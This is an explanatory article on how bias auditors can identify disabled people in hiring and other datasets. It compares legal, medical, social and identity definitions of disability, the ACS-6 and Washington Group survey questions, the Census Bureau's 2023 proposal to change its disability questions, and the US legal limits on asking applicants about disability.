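# Identifying disabled people in datasets to measure algorithmic bias

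## Why a bias audit needs to know who is disabled

Algorithmic bias is a computer system's consistent tendency to make worse decisions, or more mistakes, about one group of people than about another. A bias audit looks for that tendency by comparing the system's decisions or errors between groups, so the auditor has to know which group each person belongs to. Datasets commonly record sex and age but seldom disability, although American and European law both forbid disability discrimination in employment. To find out whether a system treats disabled people worse, an auditor must therefore ask people whether they are disabled, infer it from other records, or find a test that doesn't require this information.

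Suppose an employer uses software to screen 5,000 job applicants, and the software advances 950 of them to an interview. The application form asked for sex, so an auditor can see that the software advanced 320 of the 2,000 women (16%) and 630 of the 3,000 men (21%). The form did not ask about disability. If 500 of the applicants are disabled, the software could have advanced all of them or none and still reached a total of 950, and the auditor cannot tell which from the file.

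The same gap appears in real audits. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits the hiring service of Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, using about 497,000 records that each pair a candidate with a vacancy. The attributes it lists include declared sex, age, country of origin and education, but not disability. It reports results for women, non-binary candidates, age groups and candidates from outside Spain, and none for disabled people.

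### What an audit calculates

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. In the example, it is 320 / 2,000 = 16% for women and 630 / 3,000 = 21% for men.

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the comparison group. For women against men, it is 16 / 21 = 0.76. If the file had a disability label, a field recording whether each person is disabled, the auditor could calculate the same ratio for disabled applicants. Say the software advanced 50 of the 500 disabled applicants (10%) and 900 of the 4,500 others (20%). The impact ratio would be 10 / 20 = 0.50, a much larger disparity than the one between women and men, and nobody could detect it from the file without the label.

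Auditors often treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. The threshold comes from 1978 guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which the commission is close to withdrawing, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Galdón-Clavell uses it as a benchmark, not a legal finding. In Barcelona, staff shortlisted women for mid-salary jobs at a rate of 7.43% and men at 9.45%, a ratio of 0.786. But women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant, so an auditor with only the overall figures would have passed the system. Finding the disparity required individual records labelled by sex and the salary of each vacancy.

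Some systems harm people through mistakes. Suppose the same employer sets an online test and uses software to flag suspected cheating. The false positive rate is the share of honest applicants whom the software wrongly flags. If it flags 48 of 480 honest disabled applicants (10%) and 132 of 4,400 honest non-disabled applicants (3%), the gap in false positive rates is 7 percentage points. Trewin (2018), in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, recalls a well-known finding of this type about race in COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend if released. Investigators compared its predictions with the crimes people actually committed, and found it was more likely to make a mistake that counted against release for a Black person than for a white person.

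Calculating an impact ratio requires knowing each person's group and the decision made about them. A false positive rate also requires knowing whether the decision was correct, which employers often never learn about the applicants they reject. Neither measure explains why a gap exists. Galdón-Clavell, for example, could not separate the effects of the candidate pool, the search platform and the staff who used it. The hiring software rule adopted by New York City's consumer protection department (DCWP, 2023) requires selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by disability.

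### Four ways of defining disability

The 500 in the example was an assumption. In practice, the number depends on how the auditor defines disability. *To Reduce Disability Bias in Technology, Start With Disability Data* (Aboulafia, Bogen and Swenor, 2024), a paper for the US digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, distinguishes legal, medical, social and identity definitions. One of the 5,000 applicants might be a woman with a bowel disease that flares up several times a year, for a few weeks at a time, but who is well on the day she applies.

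Legal definitions of disability vary by statute. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers people who have an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, have a record of one, or are regarded by others as having one. Under the text in govinfo's *Title 42*, bowel function is a major life activity, an episodic impairment counts if it would be substantially limiting when active, and the benefits of medication are disregarded. According to the federal guidance in Corada's *Appendix to 29 CFR Part 1630*, Congress meant the rule on episodic conditions to reject court decisions that had excluded people with epilepsy or post-traumatic stress disorder. The applicant is therefore disabled under the Act if her flares are severe enough. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* would probably give the same answer, because it treats an effect that is likely to recur as continuing, and a lifelong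 illness meets its 12-month test. If she had multiple sclerosis, cancer or HIV, the condition alone would be enough. The US Social Security Administration, however, requires that a person be unable to do any substantial paid work because of a condition that has lasted or should last 12 months, or that should end in death. A woman who works between flares would probably fail that test, so she can be disabled under one federal statute and not under another.

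The medical definition places disability in the individual's body and generally relies on an official diagnosis. By this definition, the applicant was not disabled during the months she had symptoms but no diagnosis. She became disabled when a doctor diagnosed her disease, and she remains so even on her good days because the diagnosis stays in her file. The opinion column *AI Must Be Anti-Ableist and Accessible* in Communications of the ACM points out that designers of algorithms often define disability in medical terms, even though US law does not require a diagnosis.

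In the **social model**, disability arises from the way social, political and economic systems treat people's differences. Trewin uses a related idea from the UN disability convention, a mismatch between a person's needs and the infrastructure around them. A job with fixed shifts and few breaks would disable the applicant, but one with flexible hours, done from home, might not. Whether she counts as disabled depends on both her and the workplace, which a single yes-or-no column about her cannot express.

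**Identity.** Many disabled people regard disability as part of who they are, and on this view a person is disabled if they say they are. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, for example, counts people as autistic whether a doctor diagnosed them or they worked it out themselves. But people with an impairment may not call themselves disabled. Aboulafia and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of adults had a health condition or impairment and only 12% identified as a person with a disability. Not every health condition is a disability, so the gap between those figures overstates how many disabled people avoid the word. Even so, an auditor who asks about conditions would study a very different group from one who asks about identity.

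None of the four definitions suits every audit. An auditor assessing exposure to a discrimination claim has reason to stay close to the legal definition, while one who wants to know which parts of a hiring process shut people out will learn more from questions about barriers. Using a label based on one definition for another purpose adds error. Aboulafia and colleagues expect this to happen often because the people who gather data are rarely familiar with the differences between the definitions.

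### How datasets fail

Aboulafia and colleagues also describe three faults that leave disabled people badly represented in data.

A dataset is non-inclusive when it holds no disability data or does not label that data properly, as with the employer's file of 5,000. People who build datasets may not think of disability as a demographic category, or may consider the information too sensitive or difficult to collect. Research datasets are often non-inclusive too. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 36 datasets that researchers use to test methods for making machine learning fairer, across 142 publications. Three of the 36 contained a variable on disability or health, and none of the surveyed experiments used it as a protected attribute. Simson and colleagues find it plausible that researchers put other groups first because of the variety of conditions,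 the ethics of the data and a fear of oversimplifying. They do not think that data protection law fully explains the neglect.

Underinclusive datasets hold some disability data, but not enough. Sometimes too few disabled people are in the data. If a careers site does not work with a screen reader (software that reads a page aloud), some blind people will never be among the 5,000, and no question on the form can identify them. In *Disability data futures* (Newman-Griffis, Swenor and colleagues, 2024), Bonnielin Swenor, a disability data researcher at Johns Hopkins University, cites a review of thirty nationally representative US federal surveys, none of which had a protocol for making data collection accessible to disabled people. In other cases disabled people are in the data, but the collector can identify only some of them as disabled, perhaps because the form defined disability too narrowly.

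A dataset can be inaccurate because its disability labels are wrong, or because other data about disabled people is wrong, such as a test score that reflects a badly built web page more than the applicant's knowledge.

An auditor who has no disability field knows that they cannot calculate an impact ratio. If the field is patchy or faulty, they can still calculate one, and the result looks as exact as one from good data. Aboulafia and colleagues nevertheless think that underinclusive data may be better for fairness than none, if collectors keep improving it. That seems reasonable if the auditor reports how the disability label was produced and how many disabled people it probably misses.

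### Disabled people are in the data anyway

A dataset that doesn't record disability still includes disabled people. Trewin cites a US Census Bureau estimate, published in 2012, that about one in five people in the country have some form of disability. The share among job applicants may be lower, but a dataset of 5,000 applicants will almost certainly include some disabled people.

A disability can also affect the other data recorded about a person. Trewin imagines 1,000 applicants taking an online test, five of whom use a screen reader or a magnifier. The test is not fully accessible, so those five take longer. A system that treats long response times as a sign of low skill will rank all five lower, even though it holds no information about disability and the employer does not know that they are disabled. Aboulafia and colleagues give the example of video interview software that analyses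 eye movement and may screen out blind or low-vision applicants because their eyes move in an unusual way. Withholding protected characteristics from a system, which computer scientists call "fairness through unawareness", therefore does not guarantee that it will treat disabled people fairly. It also leaves auditors without the data they need to detect unfair treatment.

Swenor concludes in *Disability data futures* that to identify and address AI bias against disabled people, "we first need data to identify this population." When bias means a measured gap between groups, an auditor needs these data because a group's selection rate cannot be calculated without a count of its members. The 950 successes in the example are compatible with any selection rate for disabled applicants from 0 to 100%.

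An audit has less need to know who is disabled if its aim is only to find some harm. In *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2024) reviewed 75 papers and extracted 175 separate instances of harm, each a comment or piece of testimony from a disabled participant or a researcher. Finding harms this way did not require a labelled dataset. Trewin suggests checking whether a system treats applicants with similar qualifications alike, whether or not they are disabled. However, it is difficult to define "similar" without using anything that disability affects, such as the time taken on a test. Testimony and individual comparisons can establish that a system harms some people, but they do not give the auditor a rate for the whole group. Aboulafia and colleagues make a similar point, writing that missing data makes it harder to learn whether seemingly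 anecdotal harms are systemic.

Swenor notes that most current survey measures of disability assess functioning, such as how well a person can see or walk, and miss many people with long COVID, other chronic illnesses or psychiatric disabilities. A dataset with a disability label can therefore still fail to identify much of the population Swenor has in mind.

### Training a system and auditing it

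Developers and auditors want disability data for different purposes. A machine learning system is trained to find patterns in many examples, so a developer needs examples from disabled people to make the system work for them. Trewin mentions anecdotal reports from deaf speakers that speech recognition makes very many errors with their speech. Recordings of deaf speakers would help a developer fix that, even if no field in the data identifies which speakers are deaf. An auditor needs that field for the people the finished system has judged, though the system never needs it as an input.

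Aboulafia and colleagues write that poor training data produces biased systems, while poor test data makes bias difficult or impossible to measure. Arguments about one use of data do not always apply to the other. Trewin argues that developers cannot easily fix disability bias by gathering a balanced training set, because disability takes so many forms and degrees and a learning system tends to treat rare cases as noise. This is a strong argument about training, but an auditor can still compare 500 disabled applicants with 4,500 others, although the resulting ratio will average over people with very little in common.

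People's objections to sharing protected characteristics can make auditing a system harder than training it. Binns and Kirkham, in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021), observe that some fairness methods involve collecting these characteristics while a system is in use, and that people may object, often with good reason. A developer can sometimes train on data from paid volunteers, but an auditor of real decisions needs data about the people subject to those decisions, who may be in a poor position to refuse. An auditor also has good reason to keep disability labels away from the people and software that make the decisions. The recruitment platform in Barcelona let staff filter candidates by sex and age, and a disability field in the same place could let them filter by disability too.

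### How disability differs from race and sex

Most audit methods were developed for race and sex, and they fit disability less well. Binns and Kirkham note that every protected category is internally diverse, but that disability is especially so. A blind applicant, an autistic applicant and an applicant with chronic pain may face entirely different obstacles in the same hiring system, and some people have several impairments. In Trewin's example, 50 of the 1,000 applicants are disabled and the employer shortlists 20 people. If one of the 20 is disabled, the selection rate is 2% for both disabled and non-disabled applicants. The rates would be equal even if an inaccessible test had eliminated all five applicants who used a screen reader or magnifier.

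Disability also changes over time. According to Statistics Canada's *Dynamic disabilities, 2022* (2025), 64.2% of disabled people aged 15 and over in Canada had limitations that were not continuous: 29.0% had recurrent limitations, 19.5% progressive ones and 15.7% fluctuating ones. About half of the people in these three groups had periods of a month or more without limitations. The woman with the bowel disease could truthfully answer "no" in March and "yes" in May to a question about her current difficulties. An auditor therefore needs to know when someone recorded each label, because a label from the time of hiring may be out of date by the time of a promotion decision.

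A recruiter who tried to fill in missing disability data by looking at applicants would miss most of the disabled ones. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports an estimate that 70–80% of disabilities are invisible, including many mental health conditions, autism and energy-limiting illnesses such as fibromyalgia. Some impairments are visible only in certain circumstances.

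That leaves the applicants themselves, who have reason to be careful about disclosing a disability. Trewin describes a field experiment in which researchers sent employers job applications, some with cover letters that disclosed a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome. The applications with a disclosure drew 26% fewer positive responses, although neither condition was likely to affect productivity in the job. Applicants who expect this treatment may leave a question about disability blank or answer "no". Those who do disclose may differ from the rest, for instance because their disability is visible anyway or because they need an adjustment at the interview. An impact ratio calculated from their answers is therefore more reliable for them than for disabled applicants as a whole.

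## Choosing a definition of disability and the questions that measure it

An auditor's choice of question about disability can double the number of people who count as disabled. Most surveys ask functional questions, about difficulty with activities such as seeing or walking, rather than asking people whether they are disabled. Researchers then decide how much difficulty makes a person disabled. Two sets of six questions are widely used: the ACS-6, from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the Washington Group Short Set (WG-SS), which government statisticians from many countries developed for censuses.

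### What the questions ask

Five of the six subjects are the same in both sets.

| Subject | ACS-6 (yes or no) | WG-SS (four graded answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Blind, or serious difficulty even with glasses | Difficulty, even with glasses |
| Hearing | Deaf, or serious difficulty | Difficulty, even with a hearing aid |
| Walking | Serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs | Difficulty walking or climbing steps |
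| Thinking | Serious difficulty concentrating, remembering or deciding, owing to a health condition | Difficulty remembering or concentrating |
| Self-care | Difficulty dressing or bathing | Difficulty washing all over or dressing |
| Sixth subject | Difficulty doing errands alone, owing to a health condition | Difficulty communicating in one's usual language |

A person who answers "yes" to any of the ACS-6 questions is counted as disabled. According to a Census Bureau report by Steinweg, Young and colleagues (2023), *2022 American Community Survey Content Test Evaluation Report*, some officials who designed the set wanted graded answers, but the paper form had too little room for them. The designers instead added the word "serious" to some questions to exclude people with minor difficulties. The bureau has used the set since 2008, and in 2011 the US health department recommended it for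 all its own surveys.

Each WG-SS question has four possible answers: no difficulty, some difficulty, a lot of difficulty, and cannot do at all. The Washington Group, which the UN Statistical Commission set up in 2001, recommends counting people as disabled if they choose "a lot of difficulty" or "cannot do at all" for at least one activity. A broader cut-off also counts "some difficulty". *Measuring disability and monitoring the UN Convention* (Madans, Loeb and Altman, 2011) points out that the same answers can therefore produce several different disability rates. *Harmonizing Disability Data To Improve Disability Research And Policy* (Mont, Madans and colleagues, 2022) reports that 111 countries used the WG-SS in a census or survey between 2009 and 2021.

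A survey can measure self-identification with one question. Rennane and Morris (2025), in *A comparative analysis of self-identification and functional measures of disability*, asked "Do you consider yourself to be a person with a disability?" Hall, Goddard and colleagues (2024), in *Counting everyone*, asked whether people identify as a person with a disability, and let them answer "I don't know" or decline. They also tried a broad question that covers disabilities as well as physical and mental health conditions, as long as the person has had them for at least six months or expects to. People can answer "yes" to this broad question without thinking of themselves as disabled.

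On a day when she is well, the applicant with the bowel disease would answer "no" to every ACS-6 question and "no difficulty" to every WG-SS question, so neither set would count her as disabled. She would answer "yes" to the broad question. Her answer to the self-identification question would depend on whether she considers herself disabled.

The functional questions have an advantage for audits because they measure disability separately from participation. The Washington Group wanted to find out whether disabled people take part in education, work and family life as much as others do. Madans and colleagues explain that asking people directly whether a disability limits their participation rarely yields comparable answers, so the group asked about basic actions and left analysts to compare the participation of people with and without difficulties. A bias audit likewise labels people first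 and then compares their outcomes. If the auditor asked applicants whether a health condition limits the work they can get, the label would already include part of the outcome, because someone whom employers keep rejecting has more reason to say "yes".

### How far the measures agree

Rennane and Morris believe they have the only dataset in which a general sample of US adults answered all three kinds of question. It comes from the Understanding America Study, an online panel whose members answer researchers' questions once or twice a month. In June 2023 they asked 9,088 members the WG-SS questions and the self-identification question. Another organisation had asked the panel the ACS-6 questions that April. Rennane and Morris matched the two surveys, which left 7,950 people, and weighted the answers to represent the population.

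The WG-SS, with its recommended cut-off, classed about 10% of respondents as disabled, and the ACS-6 classed nearly 20%. Just under 18% identified themselves as disabled. The table shows how these groups overlap. The figures in the "functional questions only" row were calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

| Share of adults | Self-identification compared with WG-SS | Self-identification compared with ACS-6 |
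|---|---|---|
| Disabled by both measures | 6.6% | 11.9% |
| Self-identification only | 11% | 5.8% |
| Functional questions only | about 3% | about 8% |
| Disabled by either measure | 21% | 26% |

If the 5,000 job applicants in the earlier example resembled this panel, the WG-SS would classify 500 of them as disabled, self-identification about 880 and the ACS-6 about 1,000. An auditor who counted everyone who either self-identified as disabled or answered "yes" to an ACS-6 question would have 1,300. Real applicants are probably healthier than the panel, so all four numbers would be lower, but they would still differ. The measures also identify different people. Self-identification and the ACS-6 give similar totals, yet about a third of the people who called themselves disabled answered "no" to every ACS-6 question.

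The people whom the measures classify differently also differ in benefit receipt and employment. Of those who called themselves disabled but fell below the WG-SS cut-off, 42% received Social Security disability benefits and 32% were working. Of those whom only the WG-SS classed as disabled, 4% received the benefits and 62% were working. Multiplying these shares by the size of each group suggests that the WG-SS missed nearly three in five of the benefit recipients identified by either measure. The same calculation suggests that the ACS-6 missed more than a quarter. A government agency has already found these recipients unable to do substantial paid work, so a label that marks so many of them as not disabled is hard to defend.

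Self-identification misses people whom the ACS-6 classes as disabled, and this would affect an employer's data more than the reverse error. Sixty per cent of the people whom only the ACS-6 classed as disabled were in work, and the group's most common difficulty was with remembering or concentrating. By a similar rough calculation, those in work make up about half of all the working people whom either measure identified. An employer who asks staff only whether they consider themselves disabled could therefore miss as many people as the question identifies. Women and Hispanic people were also less likely to self-identify.

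The panel answers online, so it probably includes too few people with intellectual disabilities. Rennane and Morris also suspect that the phrase "person with a disability" puts off some people who prefer to call themselves disabled people. Two months separated the ACS-6 from the other questions, and changes in some people's health during that time could account for part of the disagreement. Rennane and Morris recommend asking a self-identification question alongside functional questions.

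### Testing the questions on disabled people

To find out which of two conflicting measures is right, researchers need people whom they know to be disabled on other grounds. Landes, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative performance of disability measures*, used eight conditions that the official website of the Americans with Disabilities Act clearly identifies as disabilities. Their data came from the National Health Interview Survey, a large US government survey, for 2010 to 2018. Respondents who reported an activity limitation picked its cause from a list of 35 conditions, and the researchers calculated how many people with each of the eight conditions the two question sets would have classed as disabled. Each percentage below is a sensitivity, the share of disabled people whom a label marks as disabled.

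| Condition causing the limitation | ACS-6 | WG-SS |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing disability | 94.4% | 67.5% |
| Vision disability | 91.4% | 65.5% |
| Intellectual disability | 88.9% | 50.9% |
| Other developmental disability | 83.0% | 51.9% |
| Birth defect | 82.5% | 50.8% |
| Diabetes | 80.9% | 46.2% |
| Depression, anxiety or emotional problem | 80.3% | 46.1% |
| Cancer | 74.3% | 46.7% |

The ACS-6 identified more of the people with each condition, and both sets worked best for sight and hearing, which their questions name. Even for sight and hearing, the WG-SS missed about a third of people, presumably those who reported only "some difficulty". Most respondents answered only one set, but results were similar among those who answered both sets, in 2011 and 2012.

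These figures are probably too high for the whole population that the Act protects, because everyone in the sample had already reported a limitation, but the Act also covers people whose medication controls their condition or who are between episodes. The analysis also did not measure specificity, the share of non-disabled people whom a question set correctly classes as not disabled, so a question set that classed everybody as disabled would have scored 100% on all eight conditions.

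Jean Hall of the University of Kansas has run a series of online surveys of disabled people that share this weakness but show more about who is missing. The 2019 survey was open to working-age adults who said that a condition, impairment or disability affected their daily activities or required special equipment. Hall, Kurth and colleagues (2022) report in *Comparing Measures Of Functional Difficulty With Self-Identified Disability* that 19.5% of the 2,164 respondents answered "no" to all six ACS-6 questions. The WG-SS missed 43.1% at its recommended cut-off but only 4.4% when "some difficulty" counted, so most of its misses came from the cut-off rather than the choice of activities.

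For *Counting everyone*, Hall and colleagues surveyed 1,916 adults between October 2023 and February 2024. The ACS-6 identified 1,701 of them (88.8%) as disabled, and the broad question about conditions identified 1,867 (97.4%). The broad question identified 215 people whom the ACS-6 missed, while the ACS-6 identified 49 whom the broad question missed. On the identity question, 90.5% answered "yes", 83 people answered "no", and 99 did not know or preferred not to answer.

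The 97.4% is limited evidence because the survey admitted only people who answered "yes" to the broad question or to any ACS-6 question, which excluded anyone whom both would miss. The researchers also recruited through more than 80 organisations, conferences and meetings concerned with disability, chronic illness or mental health. People who belong to such networks may be unusually willing to describe themselves as disabled, and 90.5% is far above what an employer should expect. The survey also can't show how many people in the general population with mild, well-controlled conditions would say "yes" to the broad question. That question probably has high sensitivity and low specificity, though none of these studies measured its specificity.

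### Who is missing

Both functional sets do worst with psychiatric disabilities and chronic illness. In the survey published in 2022, the ACS-6 missed 22.7% of the people who gave mental illness as their main disability and 31.6% of those who gave chronic illness. The WG-SS missed 58.7% and 53.4% of the same groups. Neither set includes questions about mood, anxiety, pain or fatigue, so a person with severe depression has to report difficulty with concentration, or perhaps with errands, to count as disabled. The people missed included some who had written in schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, multiple sclerosis or congestive heart failure. In *Counting everyone*, a direct question about identity missed 19.3% of the people with mental illness, slightly more than the ACS-6 missed in the same study, so asking about identity does not solve the problem.

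Hall and colleagues also cite a survey by Catherine Ipsen and others of more than 2,000 high-school-age people who qualified for federal disability assistance. More than a quarter of those with psychiatric disabilities answered "no" to every ACS-6 question. This is stronger evidence than a survey that recruits through disability groups, because a government agency had already decided that the respondents were disabled.

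The questions are about the present, so they miss people with episodic conditions, like the applicant with the bowel disease. They also miss people with good support. Someone who lives and works on the ground floor may not report difficulty with stairs, and someone with a reliable assistant may not report difficulty with bathing. An employer that removes barriers for its disabled staff may therefore find that fewer of them appear in its data. In all these cases the auditor puts a disabled person in the comparison group, which distorts the measured gap between the groups.

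Functional questions can also lead researchers to count people with temporary problems as disabled. Someone with a broken leg can answer "yes" to the ACS-6 question about walking, which sets no minimum duration for the difficulty. Hall and colleagues cite work by Bryce Ward and others on the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey, in which the same people answer the questions repeatedly. More than half of those who said "yes" to at least one question gave inconsistent answers over time. Some had recovered from a temporary problem, but others may have had a fluctuating condition. The ACS-6 doesn't distinguish between these groups, but asking how long the condition has lasted would help.

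### The US dispute over graded answers

In October 2023 the Census Bureau proposed replacing the ACS-6 with a version of the WG-SS. People disagreed mostly about who should count as disabled, and each side had evidence for its view.

The bureau had tested the new questions in autumn 2022 on a nationally representative sample of 120,000 addresses, split evenly between three versions of the survey. In the version with the ACS-6, 13.9% of people counted as disabled. In the version with the graded questions, to which the bureau had added the ACS-6 question about errands, the figure was 8.1%, about 40% lower. Counting "some difficulty" as well raised it to 31.7%, according to Newser's *After Backlash, Census Bureau Halts Disability Changes*.

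The bureau's main argument was that graded answers describe people more consistently. Before the test, government researchers had interviewed people about how they chose their answers. Some people with a minor difficulty said "yes" to a question in the style of the ACS-6 and others with the same difficulty said "no", so the people who count as disabled are a very mixed group. On the graded questions, those who chose "a lot of difficulty" had trouble often and in many situations. Those who chose "some difficulty" ranged from people with an out-of-date glasses prescription to people on disability benefits. The WG-SS would also have made US figures comparable with those of other countries. But when interviewers telephoned people and asked them again, Steinweg and colleagues found that neither version gave consistently more reliable answers.

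Disability advocates said the change would artificially reduce the count of disabled people by almost half, Fortune (2023) reported. Governments use the survey to allocate money for services. The advocacy group DREDF objected in *Update on the Census Bureau's Counting of People with Disabilities* that the bureau had consulted disabled people little or not at all. The bureau received more than 12,000 comments on its proposals for the survey, and most expressed concern about the disability questions. Many objected to the cut-off, according to the Census Bureau's *Next Steps on the American Community Survey Disability Questions* (2024). Others feared a break in the continuity of the statistics, or complained that neither set of questions covers all types of disability.

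The critics were right about the size of the reduction, which the bureau's own test had measured. The results for individual conditions also support them if the aim is to count the people whom disability law protects, because for most of the conditions tested, the WG-SS missed about half of the people who had them. But this is a stronger argument against the recommended cut-off than against graded answers. If a dataset keeps all four answers, an auditor can apply the strict cut-off, the broad one or both, whereas "yes" answers to the ACS-6 cannot be separated by level of difficulty afterwards.

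In February 2024 the bureau withdrew the proposal. After meeting with disability groups that September, its director promised to leave the questions alone in 2025 and 2026 and not to change them later without the disability community's input, according to Disability Scoop's *Census Hits Pause On Revising Disability Questions* (2024). The ACS-6 was still in place in 2026. *American Community Survey Program Updates* (Scanniello, 2026), a bureau official's presentation from May, lists no disability changes to the 2025 survey, and the National Disability Rights Network's *Make It Count* (2026), published in July, describes the questions as still yes-or-no. The Census Bureau's *Differences in Old-Age Disability Rates by Education Level* (2026), published in November, reports disability rates for older adults from the 2025 survey.

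The director's promise of no change lasts only through 2026. According to Scanniello, the bureau must send Congress the subjects for the 2030 census and the American Community Survey by 31 March 2027, and the questions by 31 March 2028. National Disability Rights Network participants want better questions, more detail on local areas and overlapping identities, and easier forms before the 2030 census.

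A second dispute concerns the National Health Interview Survey, the source for the comparison by condition. It asks adults 490 health questions, and officials expect to cut that to between 200 and 225 by 2028. The proposed cuts include questions on memory, fatigue, walking and the use of wheelchairs and hearing aids. ABC News' *Americans with disabilities worry about proposed changes to major national health survey* (2026) reports that some researchers and advocates fear the shorter survey could class up to a quarter of wheelchair users, and more than a third of blind or deaf people, as not disabled. Officials say the final cuts will probably be milder than earlier proposals.

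The American Community Survey is the usual source for the disability rate in a US city or county. An auditor might compare that rate with the rate among applicants to see whether disabled people are applying. The comparison works only if both groups answered the same questions. If 8% of applicants identify as disabled and the ACS-6 rate for local adults of the same age is 12%, the employer may be discouraging disabled people from applying, or the gap may come from the difference in questions.

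### Matching the questions to the audit

Mont and colleagues argue that the cut-off should depend on why someone wants to identify disabled people. Civil rights law calls for the widest definition, since it protects anyone whose impairment might lead to discrimination. A narrower one fits people who would benefit from services or the removal of barriers, and the narrowest fits those who could not maintain their lives and livelihoods without support. An auditor can apply this in four steps:

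1. Write down the claim that the audit is meant to test and the people whom it concerns.
2. Choose questions that those people would answer "yes" to, including on a day when they are well or their treatment is working.
3. Set the cut-off before looking at the system's decisions, and keep the original answers.
4. Repeat the calculation with a wider or narrower cut-off, and publish both results with a note of who is probably missing.

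**Legal discrimination.** Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the software that screened the 5,000 applicants discriminates against people whom the Americans with Disabilities Act protects. The best starting point is to ask both the broad question about conditions and the ACS-6, and to count a "yes" to either. This would include the woman with the bowel disease, whom the ACS-6 alone would miss if she answered on a good day. It would also include people with mild hay fever, so the auditor should also ask how much the condition limits daily life when it is active and untreated. For an audit under Britain's Equality Act, the broad question should say 12 months instead of six. US law also protects people whom an employer wrongly regards as disabled, but no question to applicants can identify them.

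**Barriers in an interface.** An auditor who suspects that an online test is hard to use needs to know what each person finds difficult more than whether they are disabled. The WG-SS suits this purpose if the auditor counts "some difficulty" and analyses each activity separately. The recommended cut-off would put a person with some difficulty seeing in the comparison group, even though they may need a magnifier that the test does not support. Six questions may still be too few. An applicant with a hand tremor might be unable to drag answers across the screen with a mouse, and neither short set asks about hands. The Washington Group's Extended Set adds questions about upper-body movement, pain, fatigue and assistive devices, but the auditor would have to write a question about whether someone uses a screen reader to take tests.

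Suppose a government agency uses software to reject claims for disability benefit, and an auditor wants to know how often it rejects people who qualify. The programme's own definition decides who qualifies, and none of the short question sets measures the long-term inability to work that US Social Security requires. The auditor cannot use receipt of the benefit as the label either, because everyone whom the software wrongly rejected would then count as not disabled. It is better to have trained assessors apply the programme's test to a sample of claims without seeing the software's decisions. Asking claimants whether they identify as disabled would be cheaper, but it may miss people whom the software wrongly rejected. Self-identification found nearly all the benefit recipients in Rennane and Morris's sample, but people may come to identify as disabled partly because an agency has awarded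 them a disability benefit.

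## What the law lets an auditor ask, hold and infer

An American employer would probably break the Americans with Disabilities Act if it added the ACS-6 disability questions to its application form, even to check its software for disability discrimination. The Act protects applicants from employers who would use the answers against them, but it also keeps disability labels out of hiring data. EU and British law restrict what organisations may do with health data, with exceptions for finding and reducing discrimination.

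### Before and after a job offer in the United States

The Act's limits on questions apply to employers, employment agencies and unions, and depend on timing. Before a job offer, an employer may not ask whether an applicant is disabled, though it may ask whether they can perform specific parts of the job. After a conditional offer, it may ask about disability and require medical examinations if it does so for everyone entering that type of job. Once someone has started work, it may ask about disability only if the question is "job-related and consistent with business necessity".

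The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these rules, explains the reason for them in its *Enforcement Guidance* (1995). Employers used to ask about health on application forms alongside skills and experience, so rejected applicants could not tell which had counted against them. Congress therefore made employers assess applicants' non-medical qualifications before asking about their health.

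The guidance defines a disability-related question as one "likely to elicit information about a disability". Asking whether someone can walk, stand or lift almost always qualifies, unless the question is about a task in the job, and EEOC staff have repeated this in correspondence. The ACS-6 and the WG-SS both ask about walking, so neither belongs on an application form. The guidance also bars an employer from collecting the answers early and leaving them unread until after the offer, or from asking a relative, a former employer or a state agency instead. If an applicant volunteers medical information, the EEOC still expects the employer to keep it confidential and out of the personnel file.

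An employer may ask applicants whether they need an adjustment for part of the hiring process, such as a timed test. The replies would identify some people who use screen readers, but would miss a woman with bowel disease unless she expected a flare on the day of the test.

If an employer asks about disability only after making an offer, it never asks the applicants whom the software rejected, so the auditor cannot calculate the selection rate for disabled applicants. Answers from new recruits are more useful for auditing later decisions, such as pay and promotion.

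The guidance does let an employer invite applicants, before a job offer, to identify themselves as disabled if a law requires it to take affirmative action for disabled people or if it voluntarily uses the information to benefit them. The employer must tell applicants that answering is voluntary, that it will keep their answers confidential and use them only for affirmative action, and that refusing will not harm them. It must also keep the form separate from the application. The EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance on Disability-Related Inquiries and Medical Examinations of Employees* allows similar invitations to existing staff. By analogy, a bias audit might count as a benefit if the employer used the results to remove barriers, but an employer that did nothing with the results would have trouble arguing this.

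The law on inference is much less clear. An employer that guesses at disability from gaps in a CV has not asked anyone a question, and the 1995 guidance predates software that could do this at scale. A game or video test designed to detect impairments could count as a medical examination, which the guidance defines as a procedure or test that seeks information about someone's impairments or health. An employer that stores predictions about its applicants also gains knowledge that Congress did not want it to have at that stage.

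An independent researcher who pays volunteers to take a hiring test is not their prospective employer, so these limits do not stop the researcher from asking about disability. But the results would describe the volunteers, not the employer's real applicants. An employer cannot avoid the Act by hiring an auditor to question its applicants, because the Act also covers discrimination through contractors.

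### The end of the federal contractors' form

For more than twelve years from March 2014, the US Labor Department required federal contractors with at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 or more to invite every job applicant to disclose a disability. The rule implemented Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which requires federal contractors to take affirmative action for disabled people. Contractors also had to compare the numbers of applicants and recruits, and repeat the question to employees every five years. The standard form, CC-305, offered three answers: yes (now or in the past), no, and "I do not want to answer". Many disabled people did not disclose, but the form gave contractors a disability label recorded before the hiring decision, which an audit of hiring software needs.

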